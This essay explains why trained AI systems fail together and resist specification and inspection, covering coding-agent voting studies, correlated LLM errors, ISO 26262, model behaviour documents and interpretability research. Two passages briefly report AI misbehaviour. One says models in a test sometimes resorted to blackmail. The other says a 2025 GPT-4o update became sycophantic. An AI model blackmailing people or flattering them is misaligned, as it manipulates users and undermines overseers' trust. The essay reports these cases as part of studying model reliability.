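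*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. It used 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 initial tests. In the million further tests, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, while 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them.

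Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that went by the majority. Most of the improvement came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Programs within each of the three languages also failed together on 419 inputs, so the remaining failures probably come from the shared mistake, which voting could not remove.

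A larger study suggests that variety among the models matters more than variety in the instructions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement independent failures would have brought. When one model wrote all five, the share was 24%. Asking a model to be unconventional made almost no difference.

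### When trained models fail together

Those experiments concern ordinary programs, whether people or models wrote them. A trained model that gives the answers itself is harder to repair. A programmer who finds the line that shuts the valve at 91.3 °C can fix every copy of the program by deleting it. If the trained controller leaves the valve shut at 93 °C, there may be no corresponding line or weight to correct, and further training may change what it does at other temperatures.

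Copies of a trained model share its faults, just as copies of a program do, because they have the same weights. But chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so some of their mistakes behave like random failures, and taking the most common of many answers can remove them. Suppose a model answers a maths problem correctly 40% of the time and spreads its other answers thinly over many wrong numbers. If the user asks 50 times, the most common answer will almost certainly be the right one. But if the model gives one particular wrong number 50% of the time, asking more often makes that number more likely to be the most common answer.

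*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If the votes have a correlation of ρ with each other, N votes are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 votes are worth about 2, and a million votes are worth no more than that.

A user could instead ask models from different companies, which have different weights. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often such models make the same mistakes. They used data from two public leaderboards, the first with 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and the second with 71 models' answers to about 14,000. They counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on most questions by being right. The two models gave the same wrong answer 42%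 of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Picking among the wrong options at random would have produced matches 13% and 33% of the time.

Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after allowing for those similarities. In code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The studies used different measures. Kim and colleagues checked whether two wrong answers were identical, while Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests.

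Random picking is also a low standard of comparison, because question writers include plausible wrong options, and people who don't know the answer would presumably cluster on those too. Some of the models' shared answers were wrongly marked as mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly, and attributes some of the near-unanimous wrong answers to flaws in the test.

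Later studies report the same pattern in newer models and other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provides no way to identify which one. The study attributes the vote's lower score to shared mistakes, although a vote that counts weak models equally with strong ones could score below the best model even without them.

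*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event shifts every forecaster's error in the same direction.

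Language models can fail together, just as valves do when hard water clogs them all. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). If the models had failed independently, even with each wrong half the time, they would all have failed together on about one problem in 10²⁰. When every model gets a problem wrong, neither taking a vote nor picking the most suitable model for each problem can give the right answer.

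Chen also calculated how often all the models should fail together, based on how strongly the mistakes of each pair were correlated. The calculation gave 2.1%, less than half the observed rate, so measuring only pairs of models will underestimate the risk that they all fail together. But this finding rests on just 17 problems, and a few errors in the answer key would change it noticeably.

### Design faults and silent errors in hardware

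Hardware also has design faults, which makes its contrast with software less sharp. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Intel had left some entries out of a table that the chip used for division. The chip calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the correct answer is about 1.33382. Intel estimated that the fault would affect one in nine billion random divisions, but every chip of that design had it, so a second Pentium installed as a check would have produced the same wrong answer. Intel offered replacements and set aside 475 million dollars for the cost.

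Redundant mechanical parts can share a weakness too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system. Littlewood adds that engineers have become so good at controlling random failures that design faults matter more in hardware than they used to.

Chips can also produce wrong results without reporting any error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In 2021 Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google described processor cores that occasionally miscalculated in this way. They found a few such cores per several thousand machines. One core encrypted data incorrectly but could still decrypt its own output, so the fault showed up only when another core tried to read the data. These cores are much more like the cracked wax capsule than the Pentium, because the defect belongs to one core and comparison with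 a second core exposes it.

Trained models run on the same kind of hardware, so they also have random failures. If a faulty core causes a wrong answer, running the model on another machine will usually correct the answer. If the weights cause the error, the other machine will give the same wrong answer, apart from small variations due to rounding.

The Pentium therefore shows that hardware does not fail only at random, and chip designers face many of the same problems as programmers. Their work is less like training a model. Once Intel knew about the wrong divisions, its engineers could trace them to particular missing entries, fill these in and explain why the new chip would divide correctly. Developers of a trained model can seldom do the equivalent. The relief valve also has only a few parts, and its makers may have used the same design for decades, which would have given them time to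 find its faults. Littlewood notes that software engineers reuse proven designs much less than other engineers do.

### FMEA for a trained model

Some researchers have proposed applying FMEA and related hardware methods to AI systems. Khlaaf argues that these methods are unsuitable because they assume random failures. An engineer who uses them knows what each part is supposed to do and how often it breaks. Failures in software, including machine-learning models, are systematic, so measuring them as if they were random does not reveal the design problems that cause them. Khlaaf also objects that FMEA examines one part at a time and can miss failures caused by interactions between parts.

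For the tank with the trained controller, an engineer can list the failure modes of the temperature sensor, flow meter and cooling valve, with measured rates. The engineer would have to treat the network as one part, with a failure mode such as "sets the valve wrongly at some readings", because its individual weights do not wear out and have no separate tasks at which they could fail.

That entry is still useful, since it may lead the engineer to keep the mechanical relief valve as a backup. The engineer could also estimate a rate for it by counting wrong settings in normal use. But the rate would hold only while the readings stayed similar, and the engineer would not learn from it which readings cause the wrong settings. Khlaaf recommends starting from the harm the whole system could do, and treats FMEA as a tool for finding component defects within that analysis.

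## Specifying what a trained model must do

The failure mode "sets the valve wrongly at some readings" is meaningful only if somebody has stated which settings are right. Engineers state this in a specification. The tank's specification might begin by requiring the liquid to stay below 90 °C under every combination of weather, inflow and heating, including the many that nobody will ever test.

Engineers then break the requirement into smaller ones for the parts. Suppose the liquid is water, the heater supplies at most 50 kilowatts, and water at 20 °C replaces whatever runs out. Each kilogram that leaves at 88 °C removes about 285 kilojoules, so the relief valve must let out at least 0.18 kilograms per second. The maker calculates the width of the opening from that figure. An inspector who wonders why the opening is so wide can follow the same steps backwards, from the width to the flow, the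 heater and finally the 90 °C limit.

The car-safety standard ISO 26262 depends on the same chain. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the standard assumes engineers fully specify what each component does and check every refinement against the level above. An assessor can then trace a piece of code back to the hazard it guards against.

### Pressure limits and pedestrians

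A requirement that the housing of a relief valve hold 10 bar of pressure without leaking is easy to state, and anyone with a pump and a gauge can test whether a valve meets it. A self-driving car must recognise pedestrians, but no gauge measures whether something is a pedestrian. A person on crutches and a child in a dinosaur costume are both pedestrians, but a life-size figure on a poster is not.

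Following earlier work on driver assistance, Salay and colleagues suggest that functions of this kind may be "inherently unspecifiable". They cite psychological evidence that rules only partly capture human categories and that people also need examples. Engineers can still write partial specifications. For example, if they specify that no pedestrian is taller than 9 feet (2.7 m), the car can discard any detection of a taller one. This removes some false alarms but does not help the car notice the child in the costume.

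### Examples in place of a specification

Developers therefore collect labelled photographs and train a network on them. Each label records a right answer, but Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that a training set can't replace a specification, because a training set contains finitely many cases and a specification can cover infinitely many. For instance, records of what operators did at 93 and 94 °C don't determine what should happen at 93.4 °C unless somebody adds an assumption about the readings in between.

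No one can guarantee that the examples are representative, either. Dangerous situations may be as rare in them as 93 °C readings are in the tank's records, and road conditions may drift away from the data over the years. Salay and Czarnecki also deny that training counts as verification. Training fits the network to its examples, so success on those examples is not an independent check.

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose specifying the test data instead. Their example for a car lists the expected conditions: 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. The model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of both at night. Separate targets matter because an overall rate can hide poor performance at night. If pedestrians are equally common in all conditions, a model that exactly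 meets these targets recognises 88% of them overall, but so does one that recognises all of them by day and only 70% at night.

This is a specification, which is more than most developers have when they only split their data into training and test sets. But it only specifies how often the model must succeed. A relief valve that opened only 90% of the times its tank overheated would be unacceptable, and an engineer who knows that a model meets the daytime target still doesn't know which pedestrians it will miss.

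### Where the 40% figure comes from

Surveys of machine-learning safety often cite Salay and colleagues for the finding that about 40% of the methods in ISO 26262 do not apply to machine learning. The first edition of the standard, published in 2011, listed 75 methods for developing software. Salay and colleagues advised against training a whole driving system as one network, so they considered networks only as single components, or units, inside a written program, which left the 34 methods that concern units.

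They judged each of the 34. Some work unchanged, such as testing values at the edges of the input range. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which a programmer leads colleagues through the code, because a network has no such code. About 40% do not apply at all, including a rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

The widely cited percentage therefore represents about 14 methods. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) mentions the restriction to units, but a later survey, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021), omits it, which makes the finding sound broader than it is. The figure also reflects the age and style of the standard. Salay and colleagues complain that its methods favour languages like C and Java and fit some other kinds of handwritten program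 badly too. They would prefer the standard to state the purpose of each method. The rule about variable names, for example, is meant to keep human readers from getting confused.

Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 report estimates how many of the standard's verification and testing methods remain usable when a specification or an interpretable implementation is missing. It counts highly recommended methods double. Without a specification, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable, even if engineers can understand the implementation. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, only 26% of the verification methods remain usable, but 97% of the testing methods do. These figures rest on two people's judgement of each method and predate later standards for AI in vehicles. Still, they suggest that a team can go on testing a network it cannot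 interpret, provided it can state what the network must do.

### One recipe, many models

Even if a team accepts these limits and treats its data and training objective as the best specification it can get, training can end at many different settings of the weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls the training process underspecified if the resulting models score about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that developers keep out of training.

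A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose a tank has two thermometers, which always agree in the training records, and the right output is twice the reading. The model is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the records perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, because both inputs are the same, so the final weights depend on the starting weights. It reaches (1, 1) from (0, 0), and (2, 0) from (1, −1). The two models also give the same outputs on held-out records, since the thermometers agree there too. But if the second thermometer breaks and reads 0 while the first reads 50, the (1, 1) model outputs 50 and the (2, 0) model outputs 100.

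D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in real systems. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, such as the starting weights. They also took BiT, a larger classifier already trained on 300 million images, and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times with different random starting values. Then they ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the held-out data do not cover. Some tests used ImageNet photographs with a simulated defect, and another used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

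| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Two randomly chosen copies of ResNet-50 would typically differ in accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and by nearly 3 points on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was only weakly related to its accuracy on photographs with defects, so a developer could not have used it to pick the better copy. The copies also disagreed about individual pictures more than their average scores suggest. Two copies gave different labels to 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the kinds of object in ObjectNet, and to 50.9% of the photographs in ObjectNet itself.

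These differences are small next to the fall from 75.9% to 19.7%, which all the copies shared. That shared fall could have a simpler cause, such as a lack of pixelated photographs in the training data. The seed had a much larger effect on language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models did this about equally well, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and human judgements. In the stress test, the models scored how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The gap between the two scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the real share of women in each profession in some models, but only 0.3 in others. A developer could therefore have had a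 model that relied little on gender stereotypes with almost no loss of accuracy, but nothing in the training process selected for one.

The medical results support the same conclusion with less certainty. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina differed more from one another on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-disease model differed more within some skin types than overall, but for most skin types this could have been chance.

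Two relief valves made from the same drawing also differ. Their maker sets a tolerance for every dimension that matters, so a valve with too narrow an opening fails inspection. Requiring a minimum held-out score sets a tolerance for only one average. Developers can add other acceptance tests, such as one on pixelated photographs, and D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for every required behaviour that the ordinary test does not guarantee. However, developers have to think of each of these tests. The models in these experiments are also small and old by current standards, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

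### Documents for language models

A language model has to respond to almost anything a person can type, and some developers publish documents about how their models should respond. One is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The Spec covers conflicting instructions, risky situations and sensitive topics, as well as default behaviour in areas such as honesty and style.

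Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) contrasts clear rules with the cultivation of good judgement, and mostly favours judgement. When Anthropic announced the document, it explained that models need to understand the reasons for what it asks of them in order to cope with new situations, and that it does not intend "a rigid legal document". The constitution keeps a few "hard constraints" for things Claude must never do. It also concedes that rules can make a model's actions more predictable and testable, qualities an engineer wants from a specification.

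Both documents serve partly as specifications, because their statements apply to requests that nobody has tried. But an engineer can't refine the section on honesty into requirements for particular weights, or trace a weight back to that section. Developers instead use such documents to produce training material and score answers, and optimisation then adjusts the weights. The trained model may behave quite differently from what the document describes. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, recall that an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter, although the Model Spec rules this out. OpenAI attributed the change to how much influence it had given different feedback signals. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI's announcement of its own test suite, call the document a "north star" toward which the company keeps adjusting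 its systems. It has to keep adjusting them because writing the document doesn't determine how they behave.

Explaining principles to a model may nevertheless work better than drilling it on particular cases. In a post on teaching Claude the reasons for good behaviour, Anthropic describes training a model on prompts very similar to those of a test in which models sometimes resorted to blackmail. The model then blackmailed considerably less often, but did no better on a separate assessment of its behaviour. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, did improve behaviour outside the training situations. This is a company's account of its own model, and developers must still find out by experiment how broadly a model will apply a principle.

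### Testing models against the documents

Outsiders have begun to check whether models follow these documents. For *SpecEval*, Ahmed and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write 20 prompts for each statement in three documents: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and a set of rules that Google's DeepMind wrote in 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow. They then used one of each company's own models to judge whether that company's models followed its document. By this measure, Anthropic's models did so 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

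A low score does not always mean bad behaviour. The Model Spec included instructions to help prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic safety advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked down several models for explaining how to perform CPR on someone who needed it. Ahmed and colleagues blame the Spec's wording. In engineering terms, the answers failed verification against a specification that should itself have failed validation.

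Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such faults in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated over 410,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Three language models then judged the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec by majority vote.

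All five models passed on 76.1% of 1,000 random requests, and all five failed on 1.1%. On 1,000 requests about which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed, those figures were 17.9% and 5.1%. More varied answers should make it more likely that at least one model fails. The increase in joint failures is more informative, because five very different answers should include an acceptable one if the document allows any. When Zhang and colleagues read such cases, they found principles that contradict each other. Any two of the judges agreed only about 70% of the time, often because they read the same passage differently, whereas two inspectors using pressure gauges would have much less room to disagree.

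Rhodes and Singer (2026), two employees of Confidential Core AI, tested newer versions of the documents in *BMMS*. They first had a panel of language models decide which rules an AI assistant could keep or break in a single response. The panel accepted 68.0% of the rules from OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with 25.4% of those from financial conduct regulations, which mostly bind firms. By this measure, the developers' documents specify a model's behaviour better than the regulations do. Rhodes and Singer then tested eight models with four prompts per rule, ranging from a direct request to one that pressed the model to break the rule.

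GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the strictly worded rules that applied to it in the Model Spec, while two Claude models failed 0.0% and 9.1% of those in Anthropic's constitution. The comparison is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it appears. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since. Anthropic prefers judgement to strict rules, so the Claude models may have had few strict rules to fail, and one failure in eleven would give 9.1%. The judge was also a Claude model. When Rhodes and Singer used judges from two other companies, the ranking of the models stayed the same, but one model's overall compliance score changed by up to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

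They also tested whether models follow their own developer's document better than a competitor's. After adjusting for some documents being harder to satisfy than others, they found no clear advantage. Perhaps the documents contain similar requirements, or perhaps the details of a document have little effect on the finished model. If the second explanation is right, these documents are even less like a valve drawing than their form suggests.

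The researchers wrote prompts to probe difficult points, so these percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use. Developers also have evidence that outsiders lack. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the public evidence about both how a model behaves and the process its developer followed. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, a set of notes on Anthropic's internal evaluation, the company grades transcripts on 15 dimensions from −3, a clear violation, to +3, complete alignment. This is a sensible way to grade conduct, but someone still has to decide which score is good enough for release.

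### Does the difficulty lie in the task?

The lack of a complete specification may be due to the task rather than to machine learning. Nobody can define a pedestrian completely, so a programmer who wrote a recogniser by hand would have no complete specification either. Salay and colleagues lean this way, recommending that ISO 26262 require ordinary programming where engineers can fully specify a function, and accept trained models with partial specifications for tasks like perception. The argument also applies to language models, since no employer could write down in advance what a tactful employee should say to every customer.

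This explains why some requirements are vague, but trained models can also miss clear ones. The tank's requirement is clear, yet a trained controller may still leave the valve shut at 93 °C. A pixelated photograph of a dog should clearly keep the label "dog", yet 50 networks trained with the same recipe differed in how often they labelled such photographs correctly. A recogniser written by hand could also contain a bad rule, such as one that required two moving legs and so missed people in wheelchairs, but an inspector could find that rule. The task can make a specification incomplete for any technology, but training breaks the connection between even a good specification and the parts of the finished system.

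Other critics think that machine-learning teams gave up on requirements too easily. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object to the common assumption that AI is too new for established ideas about safety to apply. One of their examples is a model that American healthcare providers used to select patients for extra care. Its developers had it predict each patient's costs as a measure of illness. But Black patients incur lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. Someone who had traced the requirement "find the sickest patients" to the training target "find the most expensive patients" could have questioned that step before training, without solving any deep problem about how to define illness.

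The critics have a good case on the purpose, the data and the acceptance tests. Teams can write down the conditions a model will face, set a target for each one and record why they chose a training objective, all without a scientific breakthrough. Kroll and colleagues warn against expecting too much of specifications, since accidents also happen in systems whose every component meets its specification. Specifying these things would not supply the missing design either. Kuwajima and colleagues, who want much stricter requirements for trained models, call the lack of a design specification "essential and unavoidable", because engineers cannot choose so many weights by hand. If a model recognises only 80% of pedestrians at night and the target is 85%, its developers can add more night photographs and retrain it, but they cannot calculate how many will be enough in the way that engineers can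 calculate the valve's opening.

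## Reading the inside of a trained model

Developers can't choose billions of weights by hand, but after training they can read each one exactly. They can also repeat every multiplication that leads from an input to an output. With a very small network, this is enough to understand it. Suppose the trained controller on the tank has only two units and sets the valve opening, in per cent, to

50 × max(0, T − 87) − 50 × max(0, T − 89)

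where T is the temperature in °C. The first unit opens the valve gradually from 87 °C, and above 89 °C the second cancels any further increase. The valve is therefore shut up to 87 °C, half open at 88 °C and fully open from 89 °C. An inspector can work this out from the weights as easily as from a written program.

Suppose the controller has 1,000 such units and also uses the inflow. Each unit puts one straight crease into the function, and 1,000 creases can divide the range of temperatures and inflows into as many as 500,501 regions, each with its own formula. The inspector can still calculate the setting for any single reading but can no longer summarise the rule. A language model has too many weights for one person even to read. Reading those of Qwen3-235B at one per second would take more than 7,000 years.

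### What a trained model hides

Philosophers call this condition opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the usual definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given what people are like. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, which involve too many fast steps for any group of people to reproduce.

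By this definition, a weather simulation that people wrote line by line is as opaque as a chatbot. Opacity also depends on which elements count as relevant. If every operation counts, the tank's control program becomes opaque after running for a year, but it is transparent if only its rule for opening and closing the valve counts. The trained controller comes with no such rule, so an inspector doesn't know which elements to leave out.

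In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that Humphreys's definition combines. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, such as the control program's rule. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, such as which line compares the reading with 88 and which records whether the valve is already open. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and nobody could discover such an error by reading the program.

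A system can have any of these without the others. Developers of a trained model can have excellent run transparency, since they can record every number it computes. They also have the code and the weights, and in a small network they can trace how a given image leads to a given label. But Creel doubts that a map of thousands of simple units would explain much. Above all, the developers lack functional transparency, because they know the learning algorithm but not the algorithm it produced.

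Written software can lose functional transparency too. Climate models grow as scientists add parts and then patch the program to make the parts work together. Creel discusses these patches, called kludges, which have no basis in climate theory and may change what the whole program computes. Programmers can at least remove a kludge or write down why it is there.

Humphreys once suggested that a process would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step. Creel replies that for a long program this would take more than a lifetime, and that someone who followed every step might still not see how the steps together produce the result. An inspector who repeats the trained controller's arithmetic for 86 °C learns only the valve setting at that temperature, which they could have found in a second by running a test.

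### Why neurons make poor parts

In a 1962 essay, "The Architecture of Complexity", the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon explained why people can understand some very complicated systems. These systems are nearly decomposable, meaning the components within each part interact strongly with one another but only weakly with those in other parts. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms divided by thin partitions into cubicles. The temperature soon evens out within a room but differs between rooms for much longer. An engineer can therefore predict how one room will warm the next from each room's average temperature, without knowing the temperature of every cubicle.

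The relief valve is nearly decomposable. Much happens inside the capsule as the wax melts, but the capsule affects the rest of the valve almost entirely through how hard it pushes. An engineer can design the spring knowing only that force. Programmers divide their code into modules so that they, too, can work on one part without knowing the details of the others.

Gradient descent changes a model's weights to reduce its error, and nothing in the procedure requires the model to divide into parts that people can study separately. The obvious parts to examine are neurons, the units that each produce one number, but a neuron in a language model typically responds to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a city, although Elhage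 and colleagues (2022) warn in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the term is harder to define than it seems.

Superposition can be shown with three features and only two internal numbers. Give each feature a direction, with the three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's reading is the sum of the two internal numbers, each multiplied by that feature's corresponding number, with any negative total replaced by zero. If only A is present, the internal numbers are (1, 0). The total is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The negative totals become zero, so all three readings are right. If A and B are both present, the internal numbers add up to (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read only 0.5. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero.

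The scheme works as long as the features seldom occur together. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about one input in 3,400. If those errors are tolerable, the network can represent an extra feature without being larger. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes experiments in which small networks represented more features as the features became rarer. Real text contains a vast number of rare features. Elhage and colleagues point out that large language models have information about people who are only slightly famous, and that there are presumably more such people than neurons in the models. They also expect that even arbitrarily large models can keep many of their features in superposition, so adding neurons may not solve the problem.

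An inspector who studies only the first internal number in the example will find that it responds to A, B and C alike. Removing it would damage all three features. The network may still be nearly decomposable, but its parts must then be something other than neurons.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Researchers have worked out how some small networks compute their answers. The best-known one adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. This is like adding hours on a clock, where 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock, but with 113 hours instead of 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task and identified the algorithm the transformers had learned.

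The network first turns each number into an angle, in effect placing it on the clock face. It stores the angle as a cosine and a sine. It then combines the two angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb

where ω determines how fast the angle turns as the number grows. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score proportional to cos ω(a + b − c). The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

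When ω = 2π/113, the angle makes one turn around the clock in 113 steps. The right answer then scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.9985. This small gap leaves little room for error, so the network uses several angles that turn at different speeds and adds their scores. Adding a second angle that turns ten times as fast widens the smallest gap between the right answer and any other from about 0.0015 to 0.15.

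Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing frequencies from the calculation. Removing the ones that the algorithm uses ruined the answers, while removing the others did no harm. The explanation also accounts for grokking, in which a network at first gets only its training examples right and much later begins to answer new sums correctly. The trigonometric algorithm had been growing gradually inside the network, but memorised answers interfered with it. Accuracy on new sums rose steeply as training removed those memorised answers.

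Nobody designed the trigonometric algorithm, and a programmer would have used a single line of ordinary arithmetic. Functional transparency is therefore possible for a trained model, but knowing one network's algorithm does not reveal how another works. Other transformers learn a different method, called the "pizza" algorithm, for the same task, and according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), one network can use several methods in parallel. Researchers know less about why training produces a particular method, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls an open problem.

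The task is also very well suited to this kind of analysis. Researchers already knew its exact mathematical structure, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the Fourier transforms central to the explanation are specific to this task. The task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so anyone could have checked all of the network's answers directly.

### Tracing an answer about Texas

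For larger models, researchers try to undo superposition with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. They run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations, the numbers that one layer produces for each token. They then train the autoencoder to turn each list of activations into a much longer list of features and to rebuild the original list from it. Training reduces

(error in rebuilding the activations)² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

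where λ is a number that the researchers choose. The second term pushes most feature values to zero. In the example with three features, an ideal autoencoder would turn the pair (−0.5, 0.87) into "B only". A larger λ leaves fewer active features to examine but rebuilds the activations less accurately. To name a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. If these all concern Texas, they label it "Texas".

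A list of active features does not explain how one leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It predicts the output of the layers in which neurons process each token separately, rather than rebuilding a layer's activations. They built a replacement model in which the transcoder's 30 million features take the place of those neurons.

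The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt the team adds terms that correct for its differences from the real model. They also copy the real model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one token to another. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one and to the output, and discard the weak connections. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph, and they group related features by hand to make it readable.

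One prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model correctly answers "Austin". In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" operates alongside this one. The graph suggests that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step and does not only recall a similar sentence from training.

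The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, and the model named other state capitals. Then, using the same prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a loss of accuracy would be, because damaging almost any part of a system can make it fail, but few interventions would change the answer to the capital of a particular state.

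The team acknowledges clear limits to the method. They gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even those graphs show only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The graphs don't explain the attention patterns, because the team copies those from the model. Some intervention results agree with the graph by construction because the procedure holds the earlier layers fixed, so the team relies mostly on changes in the final output.

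A feature's absence is also hard to interpret. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing them changed the rhyme. The team found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have chosen the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

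### Useful features and readable weights

A correct explanation can still be of little use. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing whether sparse autoencoders help with the practical task of spotting harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared them with linear probes, which learn a weighted sum of the activations from labelled examples. The probes did better, especially on kinds of request absent from their training examples. The team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

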